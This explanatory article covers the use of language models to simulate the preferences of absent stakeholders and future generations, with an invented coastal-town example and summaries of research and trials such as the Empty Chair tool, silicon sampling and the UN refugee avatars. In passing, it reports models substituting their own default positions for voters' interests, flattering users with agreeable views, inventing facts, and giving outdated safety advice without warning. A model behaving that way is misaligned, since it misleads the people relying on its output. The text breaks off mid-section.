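# Simulating the preferences of future people and absent stakeholders with language models

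## What does it mean to simulate the preferences of people who cannot be asked?

Simulating the preferences of absent people means using a language model, a computer program that generates text, to produce the answers they might give to a question. These people may be those a survey never contacted, a group missing from a meeting, someone's older self, or people who will be born decades from now. Social scientists and designers of citizens' assemblies have begun to experiment with the technique, partly because it is cheap and partly because some of these people cannot be asked directly.

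An imaginary coastal town must choose between building a sea wall and relocating to higher ground. Many of the people who will live longest with the result have not been born and cannot be asked, so an official asks a language model to answer as a hundred residents of 2075, with a short statement from each. Seventy of the simulated residents favour relocation, and many of those complain that maintaining the wall has used up the school budget. A real official could do this in an afternoon with an ordinary chatbot.

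### How a model comes to answer as someone

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing, the training text, until it predicts well which words are likely to come next. They then usually train it further on instructions and on examples of the replies people prefer, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. The model retains patterns in what people wrote, but nothing in this process connects it to particular people.

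A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has seen no training text, and this date can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have answered before the press reported them, and looked for the date when accuracy dropped. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, the model gave September 2021 when asked, and its accuracy fell in September 2023. It declined to answer only about a third of the questions about events after that date and attempted the rest. Another model in the tests gave advice on workplace lead exposure based on older, less protective limits, without warning that the guidance might be out of date. The council could get superseded flood estimates in the same way.

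A search engine can give a model current information, but not information from 2075. Whatever the simulated residents say about life behind the wall comes from text people have already written, which includes plenty of forecasts and fiction about the future but no accounts from anyone who has lived in it.

A persona prompt is text that describes whom a language model should answer as. It turns a general-purpose model into a simulated respondent, which answers in the role of a particular or typical person. An official might write, for example, that the speaker is fifty-eight, runs a boatyard and has lived in the town since childhood. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) presents a tool that writes these descriptions automatically. It listens to a meeting, identifies three kinds of people who are missing from it and gives each a race, gender, income, occupation, political leaning and life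 story. A persona prompt steers the model towards some patterns in its training text and away from others, but it adds no facts about the real person beyond those the writer put in.

The result of a simulation therefore depends on its instructor, meaning the person or organisation that commissions it, writes its prompts or chooses what to report from it. In the town, the instructor is the council. If the official had described the boatyard owner as the heir to a seafront hotel, the statement might well have been different.

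### Whose answers could anyone check?

An absent stakeholder is someone who is affected by a decision but does not or cannot take part in making it. Absent stakeholders' situations vary widely, but the difference that matters for judging a simulation is whether anyone could ever compare it with the ground truth, meaning those people's real answers.

| Absent people | Who they are in the town | What could test a simulation of them |
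|---|---|---|
| Living people nobody asked | Tenants whom the council's survey left out | Their own answers, as soon as someone asks |
| Living people who are hard to reach | Seasonal workers, people with no fixed address | Their answers, at greater cost and often from only some of them |
| The dead | The family that gave the town its seafront a century ago | Letters, wills and old surveys, but no new answers |
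| One's own future self | A councillor of thirty, who will be seventy-nine in 2075 | Her own answer, decades after the vote |
| People not yet born | Everyone aged forty-eight or younger in 2075 | Nothing at the time of the vote |

Simulations of living people can be checked quite precisely against their survey answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reproduces an item from OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people who chose each answer. The item asks what priority the US federal government should give to education spending if it wants to improve life for future generations. Of the respondents, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said the government should not do it at all. Comparing a model's simulated answer distribution with these shares can show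 whether it reproduces what living Americans want *for* future generations. However, a model could do that perfectly and still give no information about what future generations will want.

A simulation of seasonal workers can be checked against a survey of some of them, but the survey team will tend to reach those who are easiest to find. The check is therefore weakest for the people whose absence made a simulation attractive. For the dead, the record covers only the questions that somebody asked them or that they took up themselves. If the family that donated the seafront never considered abandoning it, no letter in the archive will show whether a simulation represents their view correctly.

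The line between the living and the unborn is also less clear than the table suggests. "Residents of 2075" will include a child who is six today and will be fifty-five then. The council could ask her now, but it would learn only what she wants at six. Writers on future generations disagree about whom the term includes. In 2022, Knudsen, Ahlqvist and Taylor surveyed 65 futures scholars and foresight experts on its meaning in law-making. About 57% chose "future people whose lives will be significantly affected by our decisions", and 5% chose children and young people already alive. One philosophical definition includes only generations that do not overlap with our own. The researchers note that, taken literally, this would leave no future generations for about a century, since some children alive now may live to 2150. They also point out that if "generation" means an age group, present people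 at later ages also count as a future generation.

The council's request therefore mixed at least two kinds of people, those whose answers will arrive late and those who cannot have answers yet. The council's vote will also affect who is in the second group, because a walled harbour and a new town on the hill will attract different families. Whether there is any fact about what such people will want is a separate, hard question.

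### Preference, value, interest and need

The official would still have to decide what to ask even if she could reach a real resident of 2075. Everyday speech treats four different things as one, and each leads to a different question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers X to Y. "Residents of 2075 prefer relocation" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the alternative, which could be a new wall, a fifty-year-old wall with the sea near its top, or an option that engineers have yet to invent.

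*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) treats values as what people really care about and preferences as resting on their current understanding of the options. Two residents may care equally about keeping the community together but vote differently because only one believes the wall will hold. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a value but a poor substitute for it. If that is right, a simulation could get a future resident's values roughly correct and still get her preference wrong because the options had changed.

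An interest is what is good for a person, whether or not she would choose it. Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* why people's preferences can differ from their interests. People choose things that harm them because they are ignorant, addicted or discount the future steeply. They also adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little, and so come to want less than they could reasonably claim. Similarly, residents of the town who grow up behind a failing wall may be content with it, and their contentment would be weak evidence that the council chose well. Gabriel also describes a position between preference and interest, called informed preference, which is what a person would want if she were rational and had the facts.

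A need is narrower than an interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the needs that carry most moral weight as things human beings must have to avoid harm. Of the four, needs are the easiest to state for people of another time, since residents of 2075 will certainly require drinking water and dry homes. Knudsen and colleagues report a list of seven things that the futurist Allen Tough thought future generations would need from us, among them peace, a sound environment and protection from catastrophe. They add that if the present could deliver on these, not knowing future people's exact interests would not matter much in practice. That is a fair argument against using simulation for many purposes. It does not settle the council's choice, though, because both the wall and the hill would keep people dry. A council that decides by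 need alone can also be accused of paternalism. The encyclopedia retells an example from the philosopher James Griffin, in which scholars would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. They need the equipment and only want the library, yet it seems odd to insist on giving them the equipment.

How far the choice of question can move a simulated answer is clear from an experiment by Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They had a model write profiles of one hundred fictional American voters and then put policy proposals to four models in two ways. In the delegate condition the model predicted how the voter would vote. In the trustee condition it estimated how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve the voter over time. One version of the trustee condition asked for a score from 0 to 100 for each of six successive five-year periods and added them up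 as

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ the score for the last, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later periods count. The vote goes to the option with the higher total.

In an invented example, one resident's scores for the wall are 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 as it ages, and their scores for relocation are 30, 45, 60, 70, 80 and 85 as the new town settles in. With α at 1, every period counts equally and relocation wins by 370 to 330. With α at 0.5, the wall wins by about 140 to 84. Only α, which the instructor picked, has changed. With either value, the thirty-year horizon stops well short of 2075.

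In the experiment, average support for increasing immigration to the United States was 59% when the models predicted votes and 92% when they weighed the voters' long-term interests. On contested issues such as this one, weighing long-term interests moved the answers towards each model's default, the position it took when it had no voter to speak for. Claude Sonnet's agreement with its default rose from 57% to 72%. On restricting carbon emissions, where the models' defaults coincide with expert opinion, support rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The models may have estimated the voters' interests well, or they may just as easily have fallen back on their defaults. Because the voters were fictional, the experiment cannot show which answers real people would have recognised as their own. It does show that asking what a voter would choose differs from asking what would be best for her, and that the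 second question leaves more room for the model's own leanings.

### Three uses for the same page of output

The council has a hundred statements. Seventy favour relocation, and many include the complaint about the school budget. Councillors can do three things with them.

The council can treat the page as a prediction that about 70% of residents in 2075 will favour relocation. This is a factual claim and, like any forecast, it needs support from a record of accuracy on similar questions about similar people. The council could assemble such a record within weeks for the tenants the survey left out, but for the residents of 2075 it can at best look for indirect evidence.

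A council can use simulated testimony to prompt its own thinking. A councillor who reads out a simulated complaint from 2075 about the schools might then ask the engineers what the wall will cost to maintain after 2050. That question is useful because maintenance is a real cost that the council had overlooked, and it hardly matters whether anyone in 2075 will make the complaint. Fulay and Roy tried their tool in a student assembly on campus sustainability, where simulated owners of small local businesses led some groups to add questions about affordability to the list for an expert panel. They recommend using the output to start a discussion and warn against treating it as an authentic stand-in for a person or community. But one student worried that the tool might act as "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and a council that has heard from simulated tenants may feel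 less need to consult real ones.

Predicting and prompting can require different standards. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) distinguishes judging simulated group discussions normatively, by how balanced, inclusive and responsive to reasons they are, from judging them descriptively, by how closely they resemble the way people actually deliberate. A simulated meeting of residents of 2075 in which every side gets a courteous hearing might serve the council well as a prompt but be useless as a forecast of a real meeting, where many people would be arguing angrily about house prices.

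Finally, the councillors can let the page represent the residents of 2075, for instance by counting it as a vote alongside their own. Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, separate the right to voice from the right to decide. An AI system with only the right to voice is a consultant, whose advice people may ignore. With both rights it becomes what they call a collaborator, which proposes measures and votes on them. Accuracy does not justify giving it a vote, just as predicting an election to within a point does not entitle a polling firm to cast the ballots. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) likewise treats simulating people's behaviour and representing it as separate areas of research. A representative needs a mandate, a rule about whether to follow people's preferences or their interests, and a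 way for those people to object. The residents of 2075 have no way to object, whereas the tenants could write to the newspaper if their simulated neighbours voted in their name.

In practice, people mix up these uses. When the clerk writes in the minutes that "residents of 2075 prefer relocation", a statement meant to prompt discussion now reads as a forecast, and perhaps as an instruction.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work, taxes and cooperation, and that people could lose influence gradually, without any sudden takeover, as AI systems replace them in those roles. Their argument concerns humanity in general, but it applies more sharply to absent people. If AI agents come to negotiate, lobby and file objections for whoever instructs them, people who cannot instruct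 one may lose influence relative to those who can. The likelihood of the broad scenario is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The narrower worry requires less progress, since it arises as soon as some parties to a planning dispute have capable agents and others have none. Giving the residents of 2075 their own agent would only partly help, because somebody alive today would have to write its instructions. In the town, that would be the council, which may already have a view about the wall.

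## Who has given absent people an AI voice, and what happened?

Universities and public bodies have run most of the trials so far, all of them small: an assembly of nineteen students, a few workshops, and two avatars on a website. Some published proposals are much more ambitious.

One of the earliest proposals came from Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI. In 2023 he suggested simulated deliberation as a source of values for AI. Groups of citizens would discuss questions of value, and developers would train a language model on the record. The model would then simulate how such a group might deliberate on a new question. The absent stakeholders were the citizens who did not take part. Since the results would guide how an AI system behaves, the simulation would have to be accurate, and a real assembly on the same question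 could test that.

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in February 2024, Scheuermann and Aristidou describe a "perspective deficit" in collective decisions, which often leave out nature, animals and future generations. They use the term "AI Voice" for output in which an AI system acts as a proxy for these absent parties. Besides the consultant and the collaborator, they describe two roles in which the AI has no right to voice. An optimizer distributes money, for example among conservation projects, according to criteria that people have set. A facilitator only organises the meeting, and might reserve time on the agenda for the concerns of those who are absent. The facilitator deserves more attention than it gets, because it doesn't have to invent what absent people would say. A town council could, for example, set aside twenty minutes to consider the residents of 2075.

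To prevent skewed output, they ask that stakeholders and experts in the field help develop the system, that its makers disclose its training data, and that users learn how it works. Tenants could help develop such a system, but future people can't, which leaves only the experts.

### The Empty Chair

Fulay and Roy had the idea for their tool after watching students at an earlier assembly struggle to role-play characters written by someone else. They tried it at an assembly where nineteen undergraduates spent three days developing recommendations for how their university should meet its climate commitments. The delegates had signed up because they already cared about sustainability, rather than being chosen at random. The assembly suited the trial because university staff and the surrounding community were missing from it.

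In the first half of the hour-long trial, four groups of four or five students drafted questions for a panel of experts while software transcribed their conversation. A facilitator then ran the tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write biographies of three absent people based on the transcript. The students read these and picked one, and the screen showed what that person objected to in the conversation and what they thought was missing. The facilitator could also have the model write a question for the panel in that person's name, and the students decided whether to adopt it.

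The delegates liked the exercise. On what appears to be a seven-point scale, their average ratings were 6.16 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives, 5.83 for being engaging and thought-provoking, and 5.61 for usefulness. One described it as "blind spots on demand". Another wanted to hear from a local business owner because the character resembled "people like my mom".

The generated questions scored lowest, at 5.42. Students found them too general or had already listed them, and most of the questions never reached the panel. This is probably partly because the prompt included an instruction to keep the questions "relatively general, not too specific to the background of the stakeholder".

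The prompts also shaped the disagreement. They required at least one of the three people to have little interest in sustainability, suggested looking among university affiliates and people in the area, and told the model not to be "overly polite or positive". One simulated business owner objected that theories about decarbonisation would not work without financial backing. This was a fair objection, and a room full of enthusiasts may well have needed to hear it, but the students could not learn from it how many local owners agree.

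Fulay and Roy also surveyed the delegates before the assembly and again after the exercise. Self-reported empathy towards people with different views on sustainability rose from 5.47 to 6.11, and towards people who disagreed outright from 4.84 to 5.53. Agreement that people who do not prioritise sustainability are actively harming society fell from 5.32 to 4.89. However, the delegates spent much of the time between the surveys talking to one another, and there was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the tool. Fulay and Roy suggest comparing it with an ordinary role-playing activity. That comparison matters because a short biography written by a student might have started the same discussion.

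The researchers did not ask any business owners or university staff what they thought of their simulated counterparts, although such people worked on or near the campus. The ratings therefore show how the audience felt about the personas, not whether the personas were accurate. The delegate who feared a "poor substitute" for real voices proposed that the tool list missing points without the characters. Other delegates valued the characters because the biographies made a concern feel like a real person's problem. Both reactions are reasonable, but they conflict because the model had made up the personal details that moved the students.

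### A meeting with nobody in it

Fulay and Roy added simulated people to a real discussion. In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) propose simulating the whole discussion and publish ChatGPT prompts for doing it.

The user names a policy question and asks for ten participants with different stakes in it, each with a paragraph of biography. The user then asks whether any important group is missing and has the model rewrite the ten to include it. Next, the user splits them into two groups, supplies background information and has each group discuss which values are at stake. The model merges the two lists of values, reshuffles the groups and has each group propose ten policy options. The model then merges the options and reshuffles the groups again, and the groups list the advantages, drawbacks and trade-offs of every option and connect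 each point to one of the values. Finally, each participant ranks the options.

Rountree and Gastil used AI to simulate a discussion of mental health in schools. In the published excerpt, a simulated parent raises equity, a school counsellor raises waiting times, and a teacher asks where the information would go if schools started tracking pupils' mental health. Rountree and Gastil concede that the conversation is tidier than a real one, and compare it to dialogue in a novel.

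Two steps in the procedure are weaker than they look. The model that wrote the ten biographies also judges whether anyone is missing, so a group it overlooks both times stays out. The prompt for the final ranking also tells the model to make the rankings match the participants' values, so a council should not treat that match as evidence that real people with those values would rank the options the same way.

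Rountree and Gastil describe ways to validate such simulations. For instance, researchers could interview a diverse range of people and look for gaps in the simulated views, or check whether opinions in a simulated group shift as they do in experiments with real groups. Rountree and Gastil leave that work to future research and argue from the assumption that good simulations are possible.

They have two main uses in mind. The first is training facilitators, who can interrupt a simulated discussion, see how the participants respond and try again. These participants must behave plausibly, but they don't speak for anyone in particular. The second is emergency consultation. The example is a health official in New Zealand who hears of a new virus and has the model simulate a deliberation about lockdowns, travel and quarantine within minutes. The official edits a short summary and sends it to community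 groups for comment within 72 hours.

They list many limits. Training data over-represent dominant viewpoints and people with internet access, and can reproduce stereotypes. The model may flatter the user with agreeable views or invent facts. People who only read a simulated deliberation miss what taking part in a real one can give them, such as knowledge of the issue and trust in politics. They consider privacy the hardest of these problems to manage, since the model may reveal personal information from its training data or absorb the stories that participants type in. They ask anyone who runs a simulation to disclose the software, the data, the prompts, how the output was used and the number of runs. The number of runs matters because an official who runs a simulation twenty times can choose which transcript to circulate.

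They would mix simulated and human participants only when the stakes are low, and never to avoid recruiting marginalised people. They say that AI should not replace discussion with real people, but they also suggest that simulations could stand in for citizens' assemblies where local governments are short of money, even though these governments are the most likely to be tempted to replace real discussion.

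### Visitors from 2040 and 2050

Simulated people from the future have mostly appeared in workshops, where the organisers also had to create the future scenario. In January and March 2024, researchers ran two workshops of three to four hours on whether South Korea should push for a United Nations treaty on plastics. Participants read a scenario set in 2050, in which the treaty negotiations had collapsed and annual plastic production had passed two billion tons. Two randomly drawn groups each designed a persona from that year, with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers then dealt cards that assigned participants to generations, from teenagers to people in their seventies, for a discussion of the treaty. One member of each group played the persona from 2050, and so did ChatGPT, after participants pasted in the profile and asked it to join.

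Having a human and a model play the same part is unusual and allows a direct comparison. But agreement between the two would prove little, because both worked from the same profile and the same story. The story also strongly favored the treaty. In its version of 2050, the treaty's failure had led to a world full of plastic, and participants were told to urge its adoption, which left them little room to argue against it.

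A European Commission workshop, described in EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026), began with four backpacks that young EU citizens of 2040 had supposedly left behind. Participants examined the contents, including a "sensory limitation visor" and a piece of silver soap, and guessed who the owners were. They then talked to the owners, four AI personas named Zane, Rowan, Nova and Cypher, through devices that the organisers called orbs. The team had based the objects and characters on horizon scanning, a search for early signs of social and technological change. Participants wanted this reassurance that the futures were not arbitrary.

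The objects, which could not reply, prompted the richest conversations. The personas held people's attention, but the exchange sometimes felt like an interrogation. Participants found some of the personas' answers too specific, and these answers left less room for other ideas about the future.

The students made the opposite complaint about the Empty Chair, and both complaints make sense. A real café owner near the campus knows her rent and her energy bill. GPT-4o didn't have those facts, so its answers stayed general. Nobody knows such facts about a person living in 2040, so every detail the persona offered was invented and crowded out other possibilities. Participants also pointed out that it is hard to design policy for people whose values are largely unknown, a difficulty that a fluent character can easily hide.

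The backpacks have a precedent in UNICEF's *Future Child Persona Playbook*, which grew out of a project with the Dubai Future Foundation and the design firm Artefact. Children and young people took part in workshops on how ageing populations, climate change and new technologies might affect childhood by 2050. They helped create six fictional children, one for each of six world regions, and the process included a factsheet, a backpack and an account of a day in the child's life. Visitors to a 2024 exhibit in Dubai heard a message from each child and could leave one in return. Two young UNICEF fellows who watched reported that visitors felt guilty, apologised repeatedly and promised to do better.

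An apology to a fictional child shows how strongly this format can affect people, but it is not evidence that the child's world is likely. Another fellow recalled visitors asking why the young people had pictured the future so negatively, and UNICEF itself warns against mis-imagining future generations by projecting today's assumptions onto them. One clear merit of the personas is that living children helped make them, so the exhibit reflected the hopes and worries of real young people even if it misjudged 2050.

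A model can also ask questions for living people to answer. In June 2025 MIT GOV/LAB, a research group at MIT, ran a workshop at a conference in Mechelen, Belgium, using deliberation.io, a platform it had built with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. The conference host, mySociety (2025), announced that a chatbot would ask participants to consider future generations. Participants read about a fictional climate technology with unclear long-term effects, met a scientist from "the future" and rated their support. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then questioned them about their reasons, and they could change their rating. They had started with diverse views, and the whole group became more cautious and more opposed to the technology.

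MIT GOV/LAB concludes that chatbots can affect opinions, but its account gives no number of participants and no comparison group, so the shift might have come from the scenario itself, which warned of unclear impacts. The group's early laboratory pilots suggested that AI-assisted reasoning moves people towards the centre, which differs from a whole room moving one way. Participants had wanted to ask what happened when people used the technology, and some would have preferred a messenger with a closer tie to them, perhaps a future relative. A relative might well have moved them more, but with no more information about the technology than the scientist had.

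In *The Transformation of Environmental Ethics through Generative AI*, Maruyama is investigating whether a model could play the future generation in Future Design, a role-play method that is hard to scale.

### The refugee avatars

The sharpest public criticism has concerned simulations of living people. In May 2025 Albrecht (2025), in *AI agents in global governance*, presented virtual representations of under-represented groups as a promising remedy for the same "perspective deficit", this time in the United Nations and similar bodies. Four days later the UN University's Centre for Policy Research published Albrecht's *Does the United Nations need agents?* (2025), a working paper on two personas. "Ask Amina" simulates a refugee in the Metche camp in Chad. "Ask Abdalla" simulates a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, an armed group in the Sudanese war that many of the refugees fled.

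Each persona combines an on-screen avatar with a language model that draws on a store of documents when it answers. Other AI systems, which the project calls "anthropologist agents", collect and organise the cultural and contextual material in that store. This gives the model more information than a persona prompt alone would, but the material is what others have written about refugees and combatants, and software selected it.

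A reporter for 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* asked Amina, an AI avatar, how she was. The avatar replied, "I'm hanging in there, yeah," and described fleeing the city of Al Junaynah in June 2023. Many people did flee that city, but Amina is not one of them. Her account sounds like a witness's testimony, but a listener cannot tell which details come from a refugee's statement and which the model added to make the story flow.

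People who tried the avatars at a workshop objected that refugees should speak for themselves, according to Briefly's *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Albrecht answered that the avatars were meant to explore a concept, not as a solution for the UN. UNU-CPR, the research centre, likewise says it is not proposing them as ready solutions and wants to start a discussion about guardrails.

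That defence is fair for an experiment, but it leaves open what a finished version would do. The centre suggests that such personas could help humanitarian organisations train staff, understand community needs and collect data. An aid worker might reasonably rehearse an interview with Amina before meeting a real family. The case for data collection is weaker, because Amina's answers would come from the organisation's own documents and the model's guesses, and the organisation can interview people in the camp instead. The argument for simulating Abdalla is somewhat stronger because negotiators cannot easily practise on a real commander, but that also makes it hard for them to learn whether the simulation is misleading them.

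### Prompts, predictions and votes

The cases fall unevenly across the three uses of simulated output.

| Case | Whom it speaks for | Main use | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Empty Chair, by Fulay and Roy | Local businesses and university staff | Prompt | The owners and staff |
| Korean plastics workshops | Citizens of 2050 | Prompt | Nobody at the time |
| EU Policy Lab personas | Young Europeans of 2040 | Prompt | Nobody at the time |
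| MIT GOV/LAB workshop | A scientist from the future | Prompt | Nobody |
| Emergency consultation, by Rountree and Gastil | The public | Prediction, then prompt | Communities that read the draft |
| Refugee avatars, by Albrecht | Camp residents and combatants | Prompt in training, prediction in data collection | Residents easily, combatants rarely |
| Leike's proposal | Citizens who never deliberated | Prediction | A real assembly |
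| The collaborator role, by Scheuermann and Aristidou | Future people and nature | Representation | Nobody, for future people |

None of the trials gave a simulated person a vote on a real decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes hypothetical AI proxies that would represent children, animals and future generations in lawmaking.

The emergency consultation is the hardest case to classify. The official uses the model to guess what communities will object to, then sends them the guess to discuss. Rountree and Gastil admit that it may seem odd to put a generated document between an official and the public, but defend it as a concrete starting point when time is short. A good guess saves everyone a day, but if it leaves out a grievance, the people who hold it have 72 hours to notice the gap and raise it themselves, in reply to a document that already appears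 to include their views.

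## How does a language model produce an absent person's answer?

In most of the trials described so far, a person or the model itself wrote a short biography, and the model replied in character. Some researchers who simulate living people instead give the model hours of testimony from the person it should imitate, and some retrain it on survey results. They also extract its answer in different ways, which can change the result as much as the description of the person does.

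The practice began with surveys. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues wrote a prompt for each of thousands of real participants in large US surveys, describing the person's social and demographic traits, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer in that person's place. They called the result a "silicon sample", and researchers now use "silicon sampling" for any study that replaces a human survey sample with many simulated respondents. Because each simulated respondent had a real counterpart, the team could compare the simulated answers with the real ones.

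Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person with stated preferences. In a 2023 draft, the economist John Horton proposed a related *Homo silicus*, whose preferences and circumstances the researcher writes into a prompt. The current version is *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026). In one experiment, they gave GPT-4 one of six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and asked how fair it was for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They consider such work closer to economic theory than to data collection because it explores what follows from the researcher's assumptions, and findings about real people still need to be confirmed with real people. On that view, the coastal council's simulated residents of 2075 are a way to work through assumptions about 2075, and calling them a "sample"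 is misleading.

### From a list of traits to a person's own words

| Method | What it needs | Who in the town could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic persona prompt | Age, sex, income and similar traits | Tenants and seasonal workers, or a census that counted them; old registers for the dead |
| Generated life story | The demographic make-up of the group | Any group that a census or survey has covered |
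| Interview or past answers | Hours of one person's testimony | Tenants and seasonal workers who agree; the councillor, as she is at thirty; letters and diaries for some of the dead |
| Fine-tuning (further training) on survey data | Answers from a sample of the group | Tenants, if enough of them answer a survey |
| Several personas in discussion | A description of each persona | The same people as for the methods above |

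A demographic persona prompt can be very short. In *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations*, Namikoshi, Filipowicz and colleagues (2024) told the model to act as a character without breaking role, then listed traits such as being male and aged 18 to 25. If a prompt lists only age, sex and income, two tenants who share those traits get identical prompts, so the method cannot tell them apart.

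A life story gives the model more detail. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, considered using real autobiographies and oral histories, but too few were public, and collecting new ones is expensive and raises privacy problems. Instead, they had a base model, meaning one without the later training that turns it into a helpful assistant, write about 10,000 stories by continuing from the prompt "Tell me about yourself." One narrator, in their sixties, recalls a mother who could not resist buying roses the day before payday. In the researchers' experience, assistant models wrote short, evasive stories and then behaved too nicely in the role.

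A story like this may never mention education or politics, so the researchers asked the model demographic questions in the narrator's role, several times each, and recorded how often it gave each answer. They then matched each person in the human sample to a story. The score for a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the person's traits. Suppose a tenant is a woman in her sixties without a degree. If the narrator of one story answers "woman" 90% of the time, "sixties" 80% and "no degree" 50%, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Another story with 95%, 40% and 90% scores 0.34, so the tenant is matched to the first. The researchers then add the tenant's traits to the story and ask the model the survey questions. *Anamnesis* (2026) packages these steps in an open-source platform and uses longer stories that follow the questions of the American Voices Project,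 a set of life-history interviews.

The model made up everything in the story except the three facts that came from the tenant. The story may make the simulated answers more varied and more consistent with one another, but it isn't an account of her actual life.

Interviews replace the invented material with the person's own words. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each for about two hours, following the American Voices Project's questions and adding its own follow-ups. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers put each person's full transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate the speaker. They also simulated the same people from demographics alone, from a paragraph each had written about themselves, from their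 survey answers, and from the interview and survey together. The interviews and surveys improved predictions of people's attitudes, while demographics and the short paragraphs did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

A model can also work from a person's past answers. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and shopping over four sessions, about 2.4 hours in all, so that others could build a "digital twin" of each person. Such a twin takes a lot of text, about 128,000 characters of answers per person in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). The prompt usually has to discourage the model from just repeating the record. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) tells it to treat the record "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy".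 For the same reason, Park and colleagues removed from the prompt any answers that would have revealed the ones they wanted to predict.

Such data are hard to collect. Participants in Twin-2K-500 earned $37 for finishing, but 451 of the 2,509 who completed the first session did not complete the fourth. Seasonal workers with two jobs might be even less likely to finish. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) examines a cheaper source, the repeated surveys that market research firms and other companies already hold. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares agents based on survey answers with agents based only on demographics in simulating attitudes to retirement.

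An interview can also help predict how someone would respond to a proposal they have never seen. For *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) interviewed 90 people about the minimum wage and about hiring local or foreign workers. In their tool, a user drafts a policy, a model reads each transcript and estimates that person's support from 0 to 100, and the user can revise the draft and see how the estimates change. A council could interview tenants and use the same method to compare versions of a relocation plan. However, the researchers checked the estimates only against positions the interviewees had already given on topics the interviews covered, and did not ask them about the users' new drafts.

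Interviews also go out of date. A transcript from the councillor who is thirty today would produce a simulation of her at thirty, and at seventy-nine she may disagree with much of it.

All the methods so far change what the model reads and leave the model itself as it was. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller set of examples, which changes its internal settings. Namikoshi and colleagues used a survey in which 4,045 people rated their preference for battery electric cars from 0 to 100, before and after reading short messages about, for instance, free charging. They trained the model on the answers of 3,237 people and tested it on people it had not seen in training. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* trained a small model on whole answer distributions from Pew surveys instead and tested it on new questions. The training minimised, over all questions,

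L = −Σ P(answer) × log Q(answer)

where P is the share of real people who gave an answer and Q is the probability the model gives it. For any one question, L is smallest when Q equals P.

These two tests apply to different kinds of absence. If some tenants answer the council's survey, fine-tuning might help to simulate the other tenants' answers to the same questions. If all of them answered last year's survey, it might help to simulate their answers to a new question, although how well training on one topic carried over to another depended on how closely the topics were related. Training on a different dataset, taken from a television quiz, also reduced the model's creative ability somewhat. In either case the council needs real answers from the group, and Namikoshi and colleagues assume that those answers come from a representative sample.

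When several personas discuss a question, the software adds each one's remarks to the others' prompts, so later answers can depend on earlier ones. The discussion adds no facts about anyone. In *Generative Agents* (2023), simulated characters lived for two game days in a virtual town, Smallville, and stored their experiences in a memory that they could draw on later. The researchers looked at whether news spread, relationships formed and characters coordinated their plans. They aimed for believable behaviour, a looser standard than matching particular people. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) forms groups from generated life stories and compares them with real groups. Rountree and Gastil's simulated deliberation is another example. It could show the council how an objection might spread through a meeting, but the same model writes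 both the objection and the replies.

### Reading off the answer

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers use three methods to turn these probabilities into a group's answers.

One method is to run the same prompt a hundred times, or run a hundred different personas once each, and count the replies. A setting called temperature controls how random the replies are. At zero, the model always produces its most probable token, so repeated runs give practically the same answer. At one, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, but the answers may still hardly vary. Horton and colleagues collected 100 answers at a temperature of one for each combination of political outlook and price rise, and in about half of the combinations all 100 were the same. Researchers use the term "variance collapse" when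 simulated answers differ from one another less than real people's answers do.

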